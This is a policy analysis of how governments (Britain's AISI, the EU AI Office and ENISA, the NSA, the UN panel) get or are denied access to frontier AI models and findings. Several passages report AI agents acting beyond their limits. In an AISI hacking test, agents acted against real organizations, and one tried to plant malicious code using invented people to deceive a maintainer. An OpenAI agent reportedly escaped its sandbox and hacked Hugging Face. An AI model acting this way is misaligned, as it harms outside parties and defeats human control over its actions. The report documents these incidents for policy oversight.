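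Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more of this. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. However, the administration let AISI test Mythos 5 in July and reversed its September request within weeks, which suggests that it is not determined to keep the British out.

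The administration describes the requests as part of an orderly security review. A model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software gives its first users a head start, and a government can reasonably want to repair its own networks before others get the model. The June executive order follows the same logic. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation if American officials had already finished reviewing the model.

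A wish to have Americans test first explains the delay over Mythos 5.1 less well. American organizations had been using the model for more than three weeks when Politico published its report, and AISI was still waiting. Repairing American systems could take longer than testing the model, but withholding it from a small team of testers would protect those systems only if the team might misuse it, leak it or lose control of it.

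Anthropic may have its own reason for holding models back, because AISI had lost control of a test. On July 28, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' safeguards. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AI agents acted against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Ticong counts 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

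Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and in the model's behavior, and it paused some outside hacking tests. That could explain why it held back Mythos 5.1 while OpenAI, whose model was responsible for few of the actions, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra. It might also explain why AISI received Mythos 5 before the incident but did not receive Mythos 5.1 afterward.

This explanation also has problems. Besides hacking, AISI tests biological risks, safeguards and how models behave when they have a chance to deceive, and much of that work doesn't need internet access. Anthropic could have allowed those tests and withheld only the hacking ones. Its launch announcement linked wider access to talks with the US government and did not mention doubts about AISI's security. Anthropic also hasn't publicly cited the July incident as a reason for the decision, although it would have been a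 convenient one.

The public evidence fits at least three explanations. Anthropic may have received a request before September 1 and complied. It may have received no request but held the model back because it had learned in June what could happen if it misjudged the administration. Or it may have decided to deny AISI access because of the July incident, and found out only later that the White House wanted the same thing. Anthropic has not said which explanation is correct, or whether it had more than one reason.

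There is much stronger evidence of the administration's involvement in the September request than in the September 1 release. A dated copy of the request would narrow the possibilities considerably. If the White House first asked in mid-September, its request could not have been why AISI didn't get the model at launch, though it could have prolonged the delay. If it asked earlier, compliance would be the most likely explanation, but that would still not prove that Anthropic would have given AISI the model if nobody had asked.

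Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, an American review would not fully replace a British one, even if American officials shared all their results. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and artists' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law that made testing a condition of sale could have covered Fable 5.1, which was on general release. It would have had less effect on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain.

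## The European Union: legal demands for evidence and access to Mythos

The European Union comes closer than Britain to the mandatory testing that Newton-Rex wants. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, or access to the model itself, and can fine a developer that refuses, whereas Britain's AISI can only ask. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It therefore applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

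The EU nevertheless got Mythos through negotiation, more than three months after Anthropic offered it, and did not get the newest version.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation on all such models. They have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause harm across the EU. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the further duties as evaluating the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

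According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each demand, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check the developer's compliance if the documents do not settle it. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

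Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask a developer for a login, the source code, the weights or the servers that run the model, up to every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It may require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. The developer must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" seriously impede the evaluation.

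Both powers have applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained before the amendment passed that the delay would not directly affect them, and the Commission's copy of the amended Act shows no changes to either article.

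According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

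### What signatories of the Code of Practice report

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories send the AI Office several kinds of evidence without waiting for a request:

- A Safety and Security Framework, the company's general plan for assessing and limiting serious risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming it. The plan must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.
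- A Model Report, which describes the risks of a particular model and what the developer did about them. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that it is due before the model goes on the market.
- Reports of serious incidents. The deadline is two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

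The Framework must also describe whether, and by what process, input from outside bodies "including governments" affects decisions to develop or release a model. A signatory that lets American officials influence when it releases a model or which customers receive it would therefore seem to have to explain to the AI Office how that works. The public would probably not see the explanation, because the AI Office has to protect confidential information.

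Under the Code, a signatory may redact a Model Report where national security laws that apply to the company, including foreign ones, require it.

At least one American developer has already sent the EU an incident report. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There are no reports that Washington tried to prevent the notification.

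### Information requests since August

The Commission first used its new powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

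The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organizations. It wrote to them after finding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

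Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But it has announced no evaluation under Article 92. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers were still urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations.

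A shortage of staff may be one reason. Of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They have to cover every large developer that sells in the EU.

### How ENISA got Mythos

The EU body that received Mythos was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA helps defend European networks and does not enforce the AI Act against model developers.

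TNW reports that Anthropic and the Commission met four or five times after the company announced Mythos in April 2026 but made little progress. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its own models.

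Commission officials then flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on May 29. Over the following weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, but that ENISA did not yet have active access and the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Anthropic and the EU also had to settle how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European staff used Mythos.

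ENISA was still negotiating for access when the Commerce Department's June 12 order ended that prospect. The order did not name the earlier Mythos Preview, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept using that version. If ENISA had completed its arrangements in the spring, it might have kept the preview too.

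ENISA and Anthropic were due to meet on June 18, while the order was in force. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that, by several accounts, the talks had turned to whether Anthropic could give ENISA what it had promised without breaching the order.

On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use it only for defense and did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The Commission is working on a general plan for access to advanced models, including a secure test platform that it expects to finish by the end of 2026.

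By then, ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The agency got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents this testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. That is doubtful, because the Commission attributed the access to its "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic and has not mentioned a legal demand. The Commission's new powers may have made Anthropic more willing to finish the talks, but the offer came two months before those powers began. AISI has no such powers, yet it tested both models before ENISA did, Mythos 5 in July and GPT-6 Astra before its release.

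### Who had to agree

On the European side, the Commission led the negotiations and had to agree terms with Anthropic, and ENISA had to be able to use the model securely. The available accounts mention no vote by member states or the Parliament, which could only apply pressure.

Anthropic needed a BIS license only while the June order was in force, but it consulted the US government about foreign Mythos users before and after that period. No public account names an American official who approved ENISA's access or mentions any formal approval.

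The order was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the start of testing. European security arrangements and continued consultation with Washington could each explain much of the remaining delay. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said how much each contributed.

### A demand from Brussels and a ban from Washington

If the Commission demanded access to a model that BIS had restricted with a letter like the one in June, EU law would require the developer to provide access by a deadline, while US law would forbid it to do so without a license. BIS would review the license application with a presumption of denial if it again relied on its military-intelligence rule.

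For most other evidence, the developer could obey both governments:

| Evidence | EU power to demand it | American rule without a letter | American rule under a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, accounts of incidents | Article 91 | No license | No license |
| Documents on training and safeguards | Article 91 | Ordinarily no license | Probably no license, unless the letter names them |
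| Login | Article 92 | Ordinarily no license | License, if use counts as a release |
| Model weights | Article 92 | Ordinarily no license | License |

The two articles and the implementing regulation make no exception for a developer whose home government forbids it to comply. The regulation's phrase "technical or other constraints" seems broad enough to include a foreign legal ban. The Code lets signatories redact the reports they file, but this would not excuse a refusal to give access.

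The developer could still ask for more time while it applied for a license, and the Commission may extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons. It could also propose narrower access, because the Commission may ask only for what suits the evaluation. If the Commission moved to fine it, the developer could point out that fines must be proportionate and that it faced prosecution at home. These points might reduce the fine, but the refusal would still be deliberate. No EU court appears to have decided whether a foreign ban excuses a developer under the AI Act.

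If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, in the EU, the Commission could probably demand access to the underlying model without Fable's safeguards, even if Anthropic argued that Mythos, as a restricted model, is not on the EU market.

The Commission might be able to avoid the conflict by using its power to appoint outside experts. The implementing regulation sets no nationality requirement for them, so Americans could test the model in the United States and send their findings to Brussels. BIS might object that the Americans were acting for a foreign government, but the findings would ordinarily contain no controlled technology.

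If no compromise worked, the developer would probably obey Washington, which can bring criminal charges against its executives. The EU's strongest sanction is to expel the model from the European market. That would also have little force against an order as broad as the one in June, because Anthropic had already switched its models off there. Expulsion would matter more if Washington allowed sales to European companies and blocked only government testers.

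The AI Act could make the most difference when the White House merely asks a developer to hold a model back. Such a request creates no legal bar, so the developer could not tell the Commission that American law prevented it from complying. The Act could also give the White House a better reason to approve sharing with the Commission than with AISI. However, the Commission's powers concern models on the EU market, so they offer little help to a European tester who wants to see a model before its release.

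No such conflict has become public. Lutnick withdrew the June order 33 days before the Commission's powers began. The White House request reported in September concerned AISI, and no report says it extended to ENISA or the AI Office.

### American objections to foreign rules

When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it gave the new center the task of guarding against burdensome and unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. This instruction applies to officials, who may lobby the European Commission to demand less disclosure, and does not forbid companies to answer the Commission's questions. However, CAISI is also the American body best placed to share test results with European regulators, some of whose rules it is supposed to resist.

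The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies on August 21, 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned them that censoring Americans or weakening their data security to satisfy foreign governments could break American law. He was concerned about companies applying policies designed for foreign laws to users in the United States (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, 2025). The letters were part of a broader effort by the administration to resist foreign regulation, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms Not to Weaken Data Privacy* (2025).

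The letters reminded companies of an existing law and created no new prohibition. The FTC lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It cites the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws as concerns and does not mention the AI Act. Nothing in its summary of the letters would stop a developer from sending the AI Office a safety report or letting the office test a model.

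The FTC's reasoning could still apply to some forms of access. In its example, a company promises customers secure communications and then weakens its security at a foreign government's request, which could be a deceptive practice. A developer might face the same accusation if it promised to keep conversations private and then let Commission evaluators into servers holding Americans' conversations. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluators a separate copy of the model with no customer data.

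The EU generally replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. A Commission spokeswoman said so in August 2025, after Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, similarly said in October 2026 that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make AI companies follow the Act. On this view, a developer that objects to the Commission's demands can keep its models off the European market.

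## Findings the government wants kept quiet: cryptography and nuclear weapons

The disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6 were about who could use a model. By the autumn of 2026, American officials were also trying to control what developers did with discoveries their models had made. The main case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked developers to stop looking for weaknesses in cryptography. It made a request rather than giving an order because no statute clearly makes a private company's mathematical discovery secret, although one does so for discoveries about nuclear weapons.

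### What the models found

Much of the internet's security depends on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. An RSA key, for example, contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can use this product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the primes, and there has been no known practical way to recover them from a full-sized key. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics.

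Some of the models' findings in this field are public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

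At the end of November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that independent cryptographers called the attack impractical.

The findings that worried the NSA affect cryptography in use today, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published them. The companies said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing one company's software would not remove them.

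The companies did not name the algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Prince said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

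### The request to pause

According to VandeHei, the administration and the developers had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved. The administration then asked them to pause.

The New York Times made the request public on December 3, reporting that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

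Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused this research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their December 5 statement. They said that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The statement does not contradict the Reuters account, because a company could stop searching for new attacks and still run such tests. The companies also said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.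 They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The White House circulated their statement the same day, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads Trump's AI task force. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

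Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering going further and has shown the companies draft rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The rules would also limit how far commercial customers could use AI to find cryptographic weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

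OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it gets to settle "who sees what when" in this field. If other developers agree, the NSA may not need a binding rule.

### Who learned of the weaknesses

The US government is the only recipient the companies identify in the joint statement. They mention no foreign government or international standards body. They mention NIST only to say that the weaknesses do not affect its post-quantum standards, so the statement does not show whether NIST's cryptographers received the details.

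Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on protecting British networks, learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

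Britain had this channel because of its long intelligence partnership with the United States. A UN panel and most of the governments it advises have no such partnership, so they had to rely on public warnings that were hard to interpret. On December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to move faster. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

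Even well-informed organizations set different timetables. OpenAI and Anthropic brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority British systems. The difference may only reflect that a country is harder to upgrade than a company. But a government that has not seen the findings cannot tell whether 2030 is early enough, and an international panel could help answer that kind of question.

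### The case for delay and the case against

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. The NSA warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Upgrading a system protects its future messages, but not messages that were already copied. With an ordinary software flaw, a developer can often release a fix before publishing the details. Here the fix is a migration that will take years, and a published method would help attackers during that time.

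*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, although officials see no immediate danger.

The NSA might also want to keep the method secret so that it can use it to read foreign communications. However, it has publicly urged operators to adopt cryptography that the method does not affect, which would be odd if that were its main motive.

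Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that cryptography becomes stronger when people test it hard, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement, agreeing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had paused such research when they wrote the statement.

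Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not.

The value of secrecy depends largely on how long it would take someone else to find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If a rival could repeat the discovery within a few months, keeping the method secret would mainly protect the systems that can be upgraded fastest. Secrecy would still have some value, and it would hinder defenders little, because they can start upgrading without knowing how the attack works.

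A pause in research is harder to justify, because it does not make the existing discoveries safer and it delays the search for flaws in the post-quantum standards that everyone is being told to adopt. Anthropic's theoretical attack on those standards shows that this search can produce results. The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted could continue the most important work, but cryptographers outside it would have less chance to check the results.

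### Whether the government could order silence

The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 lets the government classify information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A discovery that a company makes with its own staff, computers and money does not obviously qualify, though one made under a government contract could. A company that receives classified details from the NSA in return for its own findings also has to protect those details.

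The proposed clearance requirement would change the legal position considerably, because people with clearances sign agreements not to reveal classified information and can be prosecuted if they do. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. The companies employ foreign experts all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans.

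Export law might also apply. The Commerce Control List covers tools designed to break encryption and the technology needed to develop them. An unpublished explanation of how to attack RSA could well count as such technology, in which case a developer might need a license to send it to a foreign government or show it to a foreign employee. A statement that a weakness exists, without the explanation, would not count. If the developer made the explanation public, the exclusion for published information would ordinarily exempt it.

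American cryptographers have faced similar pressure before. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily show papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. The government had more trouble defending compulsory rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had developed an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the State Department had told him he needed a license to publish it. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court found the licensing rules an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled, so the case left no binding appellate precedent. A developer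 forbidden to publish a mathematical proof could still make the same argument, and a proof looks more like speech than a computer program does.

### Nuclear weapons and information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 act that replaced it kept. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without the official decision that other information needs to become classified, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Energy Department holds that this applies even to information that private citizens work out for themselves.

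Courts have hardly tested that view. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. An AI model that assembled a workable weapon design from public documents would raise the same question.

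It is a crime to share Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that sharing it will do either. This makes it difficult for a company to test its own model. Staff without the right clearances cannot compare the model's answers with real weapon designs, and they might create Restricted Data by collecting its most alarming answers in a file.

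Anthropic leaves nuclear evaluations of its models to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, rather than running them internally, according to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results.

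The two also worked together on a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build the classifier and test it on synthetic prompts. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Because that figure measures only the safeguard, outsiders cannot use it to judge what the model could do without the classifier.

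In early 2025, OpenAI instead published several models' scores on nuclear questions drawn from unclassified material. It acknowledged that it could not assess some steps in developing a weapon without classified information, and that a full assessment would require working with the Energy Department. The published scores therefore leave out some of the most important steps, and the tests that could cover those steps remain secret.

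Foreign governments can receive American data on nuclear weapons only under formal agreements. Britain has had one since 1958, but it covers exchanges between the two governments and gives a developer no right to send Restricted Data to AISI. The UN has no comparable agreement.

### What CAISI publishes

CAISI could give foreign governments an official view of American models, but it has been more willing to publish critical findings about Chinese ones. In September 2025 it released a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which included scores for American models as a comparison. It found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

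Under its earlier name, CAISI had also published joint reports with AISI on the two models they tested in late 2024. The public learned much less about CAISI's tests of Fable 5, which Anthropic summarized in its own announcement.

According to news reports in June 2026, the White House had halted some testing reports. A missing report alone would not confirm this, because CAISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers and may withhold results to protect trade secrets. An instruction to CAISI, or a named official's account of one, would be much better evidence. Such an instruction would bind only the government's own testers, so a developer could still publish its own scores or send them to an international panel.

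### What a developer could give an international panel

If the UN Scientific Panel asked an American developer for its capability findings in early December 2026, the developer could legally share most of them, although it might prefer to ask officials about several first.

| Finding | Legal obstacle | Would the developer probably ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on hacking, biology or safety tests | Ordinarily none | Not for a released model, perhaps for an unreleased one |
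| The fact that models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | None, since the companies have announced it | No |
| Which algorithms are weak, and how much an attack would cost | None that is clear, unless the details came from a classified briefing | Yes |
| The method of attack | Possibly an export license, or secrecy rules if the work was for the government | Almost certainly |
| Nuclear scores based on public questions | Ordinarily none | Probably |
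| The NNSA's detailed results, or a model's answers on weapon design | The Atomic Energy Act, if they contain Restricted Data | It would need the Energy Department's approval |

On cryptography, a panel on AI risk would probably most want to know the names and costs in the third row, because it could then tell governments which systems to replace first. A rival could use the same details to decide where to search. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to consult the US government on what they disclose, and neither is likely to give these details to experts from dozens of countries without official approval, even if no law forbids it.

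A panel could still check part of a developer's claim without learning the method. It could multiply two large primes, ask the developer to recover them from the product, and know at once whether the answer was right. Because the developers say they have not broken encryption, the test would have to use numbers smaller than those in modern keys. The panel could measure how much computing power the developer needed as the numbers grew. The answers would contain no method and probably no controlled technology, but they would show how close the attack was to working on real keys. A developer that had promised to consult officials on disclosure would probably ask them before agreeing to the test.

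## American opposition to UN bodies on AI

The UN Scientific Panel, which might ask a developer for such a test, began its work over American objections. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, less than two years after leading the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. UN votes do not bind companies, but a developer deciding whether to help the panel knows that its government objected to it.

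### From sponsor to opponent

On March 21, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the American resolution on safe AI without a vote. More than 120 countries, including China, had co-sponsored it. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text called on governments and others to stop using AI systems that could not comply with human rights law, and urged governments, companies and researchers to develop ways to regulate AI. The Dumas Clarion quoted the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, as saying the resolution "aims to build international consensus on a shared approach".

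The Biden administration kept up this interest until it left office. The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its website that it originated in a commitment in that agreement. In December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations billed as a "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance.

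The Trump administration did not oppose the panel at first. On August 26, 2025, the Assembly created by consensus the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which governments and others discuss policy. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were therefore willing to oppose a text alone that morning, but they let the AI text pass.

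Four weeks later, the United States took a much harder position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on September 24 that the country "totally" rejected efforts by international organizations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account from the Lexington Institute, took his message to be that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

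The United States also changed its votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee. It supported a resolution on military uses of AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime". The United States also opposed a text on the dangers of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which the committee adopted by 118 votes to 9. France, another nuclear power, opposed that text too, so the vote is weaker evidence of American views on governing AI.

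On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, about half of them UN bodies. They included the UN's climate science panel and its counterpart for biodiversity. Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, groups the UN's AI panel with these two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But the AI panel's members are individual experts rather than countries, so the United States had no membership to give up. The United States also remained in the UN itself, and the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) observed that month that the country still had significant influence inside multilateral institutions.

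On February 12, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed the members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United States had asked for a recorded vote on the list. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that oversees the UN system.

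| Date | Text | Result | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First Assembly resolution on AI | Adopted without a vote | Led it |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Let it pass |
| Autumn 2025 | AI in nuclear command (committee) | 118 to 9 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, 2 abstentions | Against |
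| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (committee) | 79 to 57, 47 abstentions | Against |

### The panel's first report and the Geneva dialogue

The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security and children. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

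The panel's mandate is to review and synthesize existing research. It cannot inspect a company or compel anyone to answer its questions, so it is much weaker than the European Commission's AI Office. Between its annual reports, it can publish shorter thematic briefs, which receive less scientific review, when governments need to know about a development quickly.

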